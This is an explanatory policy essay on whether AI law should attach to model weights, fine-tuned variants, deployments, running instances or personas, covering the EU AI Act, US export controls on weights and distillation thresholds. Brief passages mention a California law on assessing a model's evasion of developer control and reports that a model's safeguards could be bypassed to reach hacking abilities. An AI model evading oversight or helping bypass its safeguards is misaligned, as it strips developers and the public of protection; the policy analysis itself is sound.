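# Should AI rules attach to model weights, running instances or personas?

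## What a rule about "an AI" can refer to

Much recent AI law concerns large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that can hold a conversation, write software or carry out a task with little supervision. Anyone drafting a rule for these models has to state what it covers, and "an AI" is too ambiguous because the phrase has at least five ordinary meanings. It can mean the file of numbers that training produces, an altered copy of that file, the product a company builds around it, a single conversation with that product, or the character whose name appears on the screen.

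This problem rarely arises with people, because a person has one body, one memory and one character, and a rule about that person covers all three. But a company can replace either an AI's model file or its character while keeping the other.

Legal terms cover only some of the things "an AI" can refer to. Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, defines two central terms. An "AI system" is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A "general-purpose AI model" is a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The Act's original list of 68 definitions has none for a single running copy, a character or an "AI agent", the industry's loose name for a model that acts on its own over many steps. In its published answers about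 the Act, the European Commission treats an agent as an AI system that typically contains a general-purpose model.

The two existing terms, "AI system" and "AI model", are less settled than they look. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", with some double counting, across laws, standards, policy papers and academic work. Most of the official definitions derive from documents of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD stated in 2024 that its definition of an AI system deliberately leaves out liability, but the EU then used closely similar wording in a law meant to allocate obligations.

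### From the weights to the persona

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them. Training sets the weights. The developer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Later rounds of training reward useful or acceptable answers. Legislators often measure the amount of training by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares this count to the number of bead movements on an abacus, and gives the AI Act's threshold for regulating the most advanced models as 10^25 operations.

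A model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can make exact copies that work as well as the original. Today's models usually keep the same weights however much people use them, unless the developer trains them again. Weights are harder to eliminate than to copy. A company can stop offering a model but keep the file, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to preserving model weights. Once a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

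A variant begins as one of those copies. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical dialogues. This changes the numbers slightly but can change the model's behaviour a good deal. Compression also produces variants, for example by storing each number less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Some companies leave the original file unchanged and train a small add-on, which the computer combines with the original whenever the model runs. A variant is as easy to copy as the original, and deleting it leaves the original intact. It matters more to a regulator that when the developer corrects the original, variants held by others stay unchanged.

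Recital 97 of the AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, acknowledges that companies may fine-tune a model into a new one. Deciding when this has happened is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that counting every small adjustment as a new model would make the rule unworkable, while a looser test could easily miss the changes that carry the risk.

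Model weights do nothing until a computer runs them. To offer a model to users, a company loads the weights onto servers and adds an interface, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and usually some filters, databases and tools such as web search. This whole arrangement is a deployment, and it is close to what the AI Act calls an AI system. Sun and colleagues propose defining the model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, and the system as one or more models together with an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, a stored system prompt is part of the system, however strongly it steers the answers, and so is a built-in database. The user's message is part of neither the model nor the system.

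A company can set up a deployment in an afternoon, change it by editing a paragraph of instructions, and end it by switching off access. A rival that had the weights would still need the prompt, the filters and the data to copy the deployment.

Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition firm, has defended itself by distinguishing its model from its data. It built its product on as many as three billion images, and when regulators objected on privacy grounds, it replied that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database. The firm continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that the distinction affected the outcome.

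A running instance is one copy of a model at work on one conversation or task. It starts when a user sends a message. The model processes text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and every token passes through the same weights. The computer stores intermediate results for the tokens so far, and each new prediction draws on them. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give figures for Llama 3 70B, which they estimate is at least 20 times smaller than the largest models. Its prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels: 8 attention heads (the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions. These stored results, and the transcript they come from, distinguish one instance from the others that share the same weights.

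Each message a user types changes the instance. An engineer can copy the instance with little more than the transcript, because the same weights can process the text again and rebuild the rest. The instance ends when the conversation closes and the computer clears its memory. If the user reopens the saved transcript a week later, whether the old instance has resumed or a new one has begun depends on how "instance" is defined, so a law that applied to instances would have to define the term.

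An instance does not correspond to a machine either. Beckmann and Butlin borrow an example from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which one conversation passes through servers in New York, Texas and then California. A single chip can also process several conversations at once. An inspector who seized a server might therefore find parts of many conversations but no complete one.

The persona is the name, manner and recognisable pattern of behaviour that the user meets. Developers shape one persona during training. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude towards a character that it describes in a published document. A deployer can add others through the system prompt, sometimes in a few sentences. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, gives a hypothetical example of two personas that use the same weights, a polite assistant called Claude and a sneaky one called Fraud.

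If a persona is defined by a prompt, anyone who has the prompt can copy it, though the character may behave differently on other weights. Editing the prompt changes the persona, as does fine-tuning the model or persuading it to play another role. A deployer can quickly withdraw a persona by removing its name from the menu, but the weights can still produce it, and a user who misses it can try to recreate it with a prompt. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the behaviour comes from the persona and how much from the weights.

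### Why the counts do not match

One set of weights can run many conversations at once and present many different characters. Conversely, a single product may have no single model behind it. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. Beckmann and Butlin mention systems that route a conversation between a standard model and a slower reasoning model, so a user can talk to two sets of weights in one conversation under the same displayed name.

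Agents make it harder to say what counts as one AI. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on one complex task. Counting by task gives one AI, while counting by running instance can give a hundred or so.

A persona can also outlast the technology beneath it. Amazon's Alexa was well known before large language models were in general use, and Arbel and colleagues report that it now runs on a custom build of Claude. Alexa owners would probably say that the assistant has improved, although if an AI is identified by its weights, it is now a different AI from a different company.

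These mismatches already cause problems for existing laws. SB 53, a 2025 California statute, requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control. Arbel and colleagues object that it does not specify how to attribute an evasion when a system spans millions of instances or shares its weights with other deployments. They raise the same problem about Anthropic's training of Claude, since "Claude" could mean the base model, each fine-tuned deployment or each conversation.

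### Trigger, duty-holder and remedy

People who disagree about whether rules should attach to models, products or companies are often using "attach to" in different senses. Any rule has a trigger, which is the fact that makes it apply, a duty-holder, who must comply, and a remedy, which lets an authority or court have something blocked, changed or withdrawn, or make someone pay. The trigger, duty-holder and remedy can each involve a different thing.

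In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT. According to Sun and colleagues, the authority objected to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the service at the time. The objection concerned how the weights were produced, but the duty fell on OpenAI and the ban applied to the service. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures for users. Sun and colleagues see a possible gap here, since the disputed data may already have influenced the model, which the remedy did not address. The case could accurately be described as regulation of a model, a company or a product.

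In the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a trigger is a fact about the weights, namely that training them took more than 10^25 operations. The duties fall on the "provider", which Article 3 defines as a person, company, public authority or other body. Under Article 93 in the European Commission's text of July 2026, the Commission may request the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* places that at the extreme end of the available measures. Article 3 defines the recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can disable it for everyone, but if it has released the weights, it has to rely on other people to delete their copies.

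The best-known US attempt at a trigger based on weights was SB 1047, a California bill that in its final form covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue for damages, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger based on the company, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research. They also describe a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 operations places a developer under duties that cover its whole business, including problems such as sabotage by staff that inspecting a model would not reveal. Someone could therefore reject compute as a trigger and still support the duties that follow from it.

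A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model, reasoning that components added at the system level had brought out the behaviour.

In all of these cases, the duty falls on a human or an organisation. Policy writers commonly call the company that trains a model the developer and the company that puts it to use the deployer. The AI Act divides the roles differently. A firm that builds someone else's model into an app under its own name is a "downstream provider", and a "deployer" is anyone who uses the finished system professionally, such as a clinic that adopts the app.

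It can be hard to find the human responsible for an AI agent's action when agents copy themselves and call on one another. Some lawyers also want the option of penalising the AI itself. Arbel and colleagues propose a separate kind of identity for each task. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity sorts AI agents into distinct, lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent that acted.

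### The nurse example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2×10^26 operations, twenty times the EU's threshold and twice SB 1047's. The developer licenses the weights to a second company, which fine-tunes them with 10^22 operations, one twenty-thousandth of the original amount, and launches an app. The app runs 40,000 conversations at once in two countries and offers six characters. One character, presented as a nurse, gives dangerous advice, and a user who follows it is harmed.

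This story involves one original model, one variant, one app, six personas and 40,000 running instances. The fault could lie at any level. If it dates from the original training, every other company that licensed the weights may have it too. If the fine-tuning introduced it, all six characters could share it, including the five that nobody has complained about. It may come from the nurse's system prompt, which forbids the character to send anyone to a doctor. Or it may have arisen in one long, unusual conversation and be hard to reproduce. Neither company is likely to know which of these is the cause when the complaint arrives.

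They still have to act, and the unit they choose determines how far the action reaches. Recalling the original weights would take down products whose makers did nothing wrong. Removing the nurse from the menu would cause almost no disruption, but it might leave in service a variant that gives the same advice under another name. Closing the conversation would protect only the user who has already been harmed. A lawsuit needs a defendant that exists in law and has some money, as the two companies do and the nurse does not. What should the companies report, what should an authority in either country withdraw, and whom should the user sue?

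## The case for regulating model weights, and what export controls show

Governments have come closest to regulating weights directly through export controls, which govern what may leave a country and which foreigners may have it. The fullest official argument for controlling weights this way is in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule deals with the chips that developers use to train models. The part on weights was new, and it is a useful test of regulating them because the bureau had to decide which weights to control, who could hold them and under what conditions.

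### Why start with the file

The bureau first argues that a hostile state would gain little by stealing everything except a model's weights. A model without trained weights produces meaningless output, and the architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer.

Weights are also expensive to make. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, so few organisations can do it and a regulator has only those few to watch. A government can restrict the chips too, which makes it hard for anyone who can't obtain the weights to train a substitute.

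A rule about weights can also apply early. Developers set a compute budget before training starts, so they know well in advance whether a model will cross a threshold. In the nurse example, a rule triggered by the 2×10^26 training operations would have applied before the second company licensed the model and wrote the nurse prompt, whereas a rule triggered by the character's advice would apply only after the character had given it.

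The bureau worried most about losing control of the weights. They are so easy to copy that a single leak would be difficult to contain. Anyone who has them can also more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping to develop a biological weapon. Someone with only an account has to get past those safeguards while the company monitors their use, and the company can close the account. The bureau warned that a terrorist group with the weights could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities" of the model.

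Export law also suits weights because it developed around things that change hands, such as machines and source code, and a file of weights can change hands too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a later dispute, accepts that giving someone the weights probably counts as a "release" of technology, which can require a licence. It quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

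This is a good case for regulating weights, but it mostly addresses the danger that a hostile state or criminal group will acquire an ability it could not have built. Regulating weights would do much less to protect the user whom the nurse harmed, because everything in that story could happen with the weights kept where the licence required.

### What 4E091 covered

The Diffusion Rule created a new export control code, 4E091, for the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and it included a method of counting those operations. For each piece of data, training a simple network takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. Training a model with N parameters on D pieces of data therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17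 trillion tokens of text.

The bureau thought a lower threshold would be pointless, because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered models of the same class. It conceded that compute is only a proxy for capability and that better measures might appear.

Two exemptions narrowed the control further. One covered published weights and models built from them with a limited amount of further training. The bureau knew of no published model above 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study such models for safety, and small firms had built some of the best translation software on them. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), ends its security conditions with a statement that none of them prevents the "intentional publication"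 of weights. An American company could therefore have posted its best model online without a licence, although it would have needed one to send the same model privately to a customer in Brazil.

The other exemption was for closed models weaker than the best published one, since nobody would bother to steal them. The test compared training compute. Officials would estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best published one, and any closed model trained with fewer would be exempt. Later improvements in algorithms would not lower this threshold, so it could only rise, and each stronger open release from any country might exempt more American models. A developer with secret, more efficient methods might also train a closed model that outperformed every open one while staying under the threshold. The exemption probably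 made no difference in January 2025, when the best published models were below 10^26 operations anyway, but it would have mattered more each year.

The rule required a licence to export the remaining weights anywhere in the world. Officials would normally refuse one unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from those places could use a standing exception instead of applying for a licence. They could keep weights in most other countries, though not in China or other "countries of concern", if the building and the computers were secure enough. Under the rule, the United States also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on chips covered by American export law.

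The export controls defined "secure enough" in detail. Data centres had to meet a demanding US government standard for cloud services and undergo an outside audit every year. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Weights had to be stored on devices that held no other organisation's data.

The operator also had to limit how fast data could flow out of any interface through which the weights might leak. If the limit was high enough to let the whole file out within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-secured API, which lets other software send requests to the model and receive answers. This condition would have affected most large services. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which could leak in six months at about 127 kilobytes a second.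 The nurse app sends out more than thirty times as much, assuming each of its 40,000 conversations produces perhaps 100 bytes of text a second.

The bureau let people anywhere go on using even the most advanced models through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". This included the company in Brazil that could not have the weights. Approved data centres abroad could also rent out computing power for inference (running a finished model), and the United States would limit this only if it put the same limits on computers at home. The bureau presented this as a strength of the policy, since foreigners would get the benefits of a model while its weights stayed protected.

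### A rule on the books that nobody enforces

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", said it would not enforce it, and promised to rescind it.

It had still not done so a year later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. In a decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), it found that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. It also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO disagreed, because the department had told its staff to ignore the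 rule for every company, without tying this instruction to any further procedure that might revise it.

The decision allows Congress to nullify the non-enforcement policy by joint resolution, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains. The president would have to sign the resolution, or Congress would have to override a veto. The decision does not itself restart enforcement.

Commerce made one attempt to finish rescinding the Diffusion Rule, through a final rule that the government's published agenda described as rescinding "portions" of it. Commerce sent the final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). As of 7 August 2026, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still listed 4E091 weights among the items that companies could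 export under the exception. The eCFR is a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, but it is not an official legal edition. Commerce has meanwhile kept working on chip controls, including guidance of 31 May on sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

The Diffusion Rule therefore provides a detailed design but no results. Nobody knows whether the storage conditions would have stopped a capable spy service, how many licences companies would have sought, or whether officials could have kept the moving exemption up to date.

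### The order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further, using export law on two particular models. It sent Anthropic a letter naming Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models at the time. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

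The order covered weights, access and people. Anthropic needed a licence to send or take either model out of the United States, which would include moving the weights. It also needed one to "release" a model to a foreign national, and Commerce treated an ordinary exchange over the internet as a release. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the ban applied to any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had left access through APIs unrestricted and required no licence for the regular staff of American and allied companies.

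The order restricted who could receive the technology, but Anthropic replied that it could not screen out foreigners at short notice and switched both models off worldwide, including for Americans.

The licence requirement lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but made no such allowance for Fable 5. On 30 June it dropped the requirement for both. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that a licence is "no longer required" to export either model or release it to foreigners inside the country. Anthropic had by then added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and planned to restore access the next day.

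The order's legal basis looks weak. Mayer Brown points out that under advisory opinions the bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce dropped the order a week later.

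The Harvard Law Review essay addresses the central question of whether letting someone use a model releases the technology in it. A user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Commerce would probably point to distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a strong model and training another model on the answers. If a rival can reproduce the model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a transfer. The essay replies with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States. This is a persuasive reading of the existing text, but the factual comparison depends on distillation being similarly laborious, which is open to doubt.

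The essay also assumes that Commerce had rescinded the Diffusion Rule, and with it 4E091, the code number for weights, but GAO had found a month earlier that the rule was still in effect. This hardly affects the argument, because 4E091 controls the file and would not have let Commerce cut off a single user.

Rozenshtein has raised the possibility of controlling individual answers instead. If an answer contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, that answer might itself be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received it. The June letter did not take this approach, and did not specify which controlled items the models might help someone develop. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish the technical features that worry it, so that every developer would know in advance which models needed a licence. That would bring back a trigger based on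 the model, though probably a better one than compute.

### China's draft and the American pre-release review

China's commerce ministry has proposed a distinction similar to the Diffusion Rule's. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese company would face controls if it installed a restricted model on servers in Singapore, but not if it served customers there from a data centre in China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect.

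Two rival governments thus drew much the same line between the weights file and its use. This is only weak evidence that the line is right for safety, because both countries have companies that want to sell access to their models abroad, and controlling only the file lets them do so.

Another US measure, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, applies before release. It set up what Mayer Brown describes as voluntary collaboration between developers and the government on the deployment of frontier models, the most advanced of their time. The order applies to a "covered frontier model", which reportedly excludes open models. On 26 June another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, said that it had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners. This arrangement is triggered by a model, but the government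 influenced the model's deployment, including when it began and who had access.

### Capability without the file

Critics of a weights rule can point to June 2026, when officials were alarmed that people might get past the safeguards of a model they could already use. Guarding the weights would not have prevented that. An account may be enough for a foreign intelligence service that wants help finding software flaws.

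The best reply is that a company can withdraw access to a model it hosts. Anthropic turned off two models worldwide within about a day, which it could not have done if outsiders had held copies. It then changed the safeguards and planned to turn the models back on. A company that keeps the weights can also log requests, limit their number and close accounts. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions required approved data centres to keep records of use. On this view, a government should control who gets the weights, because copies cannot be recalled, and deal with misuse of the service by other means.

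That reply concedes that weights are only one target among several, and the "other means" have to operate on the deployment, where the users are. The June order also showed that those means are still imprecise, since Anthropic could not shut out foreigners without shutting out everyone. But the objection gives no reason to leave the weights unprotected. If anything, a government that relies on cutting off access needs them to stay where they are.

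### Capability through distillation

Distillation is a bigger problem for the argument, because it can move some of a model's abilities across a border even if the weights never leave the country. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

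How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed American official who said the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. If the American official is right, a perfect control on weights would have protected much less of the American lead than its supporters hoped.

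The Diffusion Rule already addressed this problem. A technical note to 4E091 covers models that learn from another model's unpublished output. If more than a tenth of a new model's training operations involve such data from a single source model, and the source model's weights are also unpublished, the developer has to add all of the source model's training operations to the new model's total, as if it had performed them itself. Suppose a rival trains a new model with 5×10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold, and uses a fifth of them to train on answers from the nurse developer's closed model. The count rises by 2×10^26, so the new model needs a licence like the old one.

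The provision was clever but had large gaps. A developer could escape it by keeping the share to 8%, by using training data that somebody had already published, or by publishing the finished model, since 4E091 did not apply to published weights. The note also depended on developers to count honestly. In principle it could apply to a laboratory in China that trained on chips covered by American law, but it is hard to see who would have checked that laboratory's training data.

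A second reply is that distillation still takes chips. After collecting answers, the rival must train a model on them, so chip controls limit what it can do. This helps, although distilling is meant to get more capability out of the computing power one has. The more direct defence is for the developer to notice suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts, which again happens at the deployment. The rule's limit on output rates also operates there. It could stop someone smuggling out the weights file through an interface, but distillation uses the answers that the interface exists to provide.

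### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published weights, a rule that attaches to them has little left to do, since nobody can recall the copies.

Supporters of weight controls can accept all of this and argue that a rule about weights is most useful just before publication. If publication is irreversible, the check should come while one company still has the file and can decide whether to release it. Once the weights are published, people can run them on their own machines, with whatever prompts and characters they like and no provider to supervise them, so rules about instances or personas don't offer the same opportunity.

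Governments have held back from restricting open weights. The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, and the American pre-release review reportedly leaves out open models. China's draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. There are respectable reasons for this restraint. Open release benefits researchers and small firms. American export law has also long made an exception for published material, which the Harvard Law Review essay connects to the constitutional protection of free access to information. And a country that forbids its own companies to publish weights cannot stop companies elsewhere from publishing theirs.

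The bureau's judgement rested partly on the fact that, in January 2025, the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. The bureau promised to keep watching the risks and to consider action if they grew, but the rule contained no mechanism for that. Under the rule's second exemption, a powerful open release would have loosened the controls on closed models, and the release itself would have needed no licence.

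## When a fine-tuned model counts as a new model

Any rule that attaches to weights has to deal with altered copies of them. In the nurse example, the second company took weights that had been trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tuned them with another 10^22. A lawyer could call the result the old model, a new model, or something whose status depends on what it can now do.

### Ancestry, effort or ability

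The simplest approach is to let a variant keep its parent's status no matter how much it changes. This makes most sense when the concern is that a dangerous ability will spread, because nearly all of a variant's ability usually comes from the original training. If a little further training ended the parent's status, anyone could easily escape a control on weights, and a little training can also remove safeguards. Inheritance is also easy to administer, because nobody has to measure the change. But it doesn't settle who is responsible for the change, which the original developer did not make and may not know about.

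The best argument for treating a heavily modified variant as a new model, and holding the company that modified it responsible, is that this company chose the data, knows what the change was for and can test the result. EU product law already works roughly like this. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general handbook on product rules, a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. It is difficult to decide how much change is enough to make a model new.

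A regulator could also ignore the variant's history and judge its present abilities. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether it inherited that ability or acquired it later, while a variant that compression has ruined is harmless even if its parent was dangerous. The AI Act partly allows this approach. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, but the Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Judging abilities requires testing, however, and in its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) conceded that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent.

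### Inheritance in the Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule counted the operations used in both original training and fine-tuning under 4E091, its code for model weights, so a variant's total could never be lower than its parent's. A note on models trained abroad explicitly kept fine-tuned and quantised (compressed) versions under control. A compressed copy may be noticeably weaker than the original, but it stayed controlled because the threshold measured operations already performed, which compression does not undo.

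The rule also contained a 25 percent test, which restricted some fine-tuning but did not define a new model. The U.S. Department of Commerce barred approved data centres from training 4E091 models without permission outside the United States and its 18 listed partners, or for customers headquartered elsewhere. They could still fine-tune such a model if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. For the nurse app's parent model, the limit was 5×10^25 operations. The department treated anything beyond that as advanced training, which it wanted to keep in friendly countries. The variant remained under 4E091 whether or not the fine-tuning exceeded the limit.

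A similar figure applied to models built on published weights, which kept the original model's exemption unless the extra training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The explanatory text printed with the rule gave the first figure as 2×10^25.) Suppose a company took a published model trained with 9×10^25 operations, added 2×10^25 and did not publish the new weights. The total of 1.1×10^26 is over the 10^26 threshold, but the company could have exported the new model without a licence because the model inherited the original's exemption.

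### The Commission's one-third line

The EU treats a developer's changes to its own model differently from an outsider's. The model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and it remains the same model when its developer changes it afterwards. The developer has to keep the documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, continue assessing the risks.

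Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission repeats this threshold in its *General FAQ* and expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

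The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number to treat large and small models alike. By the 6 × N × D formula that the Diffusion Rule also used, each token takes as much compute in fine-tuning a whole model as it did in the original training. A company that fine-tunes a whole model therefore exceeds the threshold only if it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer did. If the nurse app's parent model has a trillion parameters, its developer used about 33 trillion tokens. The second company used about 1.7 billion, and would have needed more than 11 trillion to exceed the threshold.

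In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed. At that rate, the nurse fine-tune takes about 5,600 chip-hours, or less than four days on 64 chips. Reaching the threshold of a third of the parent model's training compute would take 10,000 chips about five months.

Some modifiers will not know how much computing the original took, perhaps because the developer has not told them. If they cannot estimate it either, the line becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a parent with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For a very large parent, this is lower than the line that applies when the original figure is known. A company that spent 10^25 operations modifying the nurse app's parent would become a provider if it could not estimate the original figure, but not if it knew it. Modifiers therefore have a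 reason to ask, and a developer has some power to push duties onto its customers by withholding the figure.

Once a modification crosses the threshold, the new provider's duties depend on whether the parent model poses systemic risk. If it does not, the provider only has to document its own modification, summarise the data it added and apply a copyright policy to that data. If it does, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The provider must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties of testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen so large a change.

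The threshold was far lower in the draft that the Commission consulted on in spring 2025. *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, puts it at around 3×10^21 operations, about a third of what the nurse fine-tune used. For a parent model of this size, the final text raised the threshold about 20,000-fold.

| Line | Operations, for the nurse app's parent | The fine-tune of 10^22 |
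|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, fine-tuning in approved data centres (25 percent) | 5×10^25 | 5,000 times below |
| Commission guidelines (one third) | 6.7×10^25 | about 6,700 times below |
| Commission guidelines, parent's compute unknown | 3.3×10^24 | about 330 times below |
| Commission draft, spring 2025 | about 3×10^21 | about 3 times above |

### Compressed and distilled models

Compression takes little or no further training, so an outsider who only compresses a model will almost never become its provider in the EU. A version compressed by the original developer counts as the same model as the original.

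Distillation is harder to classify. A distilled model usually has its own weights and is not a modified copy of its parent, the model it learned from, so a test of how much someone has changed the parent does not fit it. Rules also differ on whether the parent's training compute counts towards the distilled model's total. The Diffusion Rule counted all of it once a developer relied heavily enough on a closed model's unpublished answers. The Commission leaves it out and adds only the compute used to produce the answers, if those are not public.

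The American and European counts differ greatly for the rival in the discussion of export controls. It spent a fifth of its 5×10^24 training operations on the closed model's answers, which brought its American count to about 2×10^26. The European count starts at 5×10^24 and adds the operations used to generate the answers. Those come to about 3.3×10^24 if the rival's model has a tenth of the parent's parameters and was trained on every generated answer exactly once, for a total of roughly 8×10^24. The model is therefore at twice the American threshold but just under the European one, even though the European threshold is ten times lower.

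The Commission doesn't say why it leaves out the parent model. A likely reason is that companies seldom know how much computing went into a competitor's model. The main safeguard is then the power to designate a model by its capabilities, which works only if somebody notices the model and tests it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Its duties apply only to developers that have themselves used that much computing, so they don't cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's model on a small scale. The law has no provision that adds a parent model's computing to the total for a model distilled from it.

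SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and on any "substantially modified" version of their existing models. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model made by distilling a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The June text therefore shows how a legislature might write a distillation clause, but it may not match what companies now have to do.

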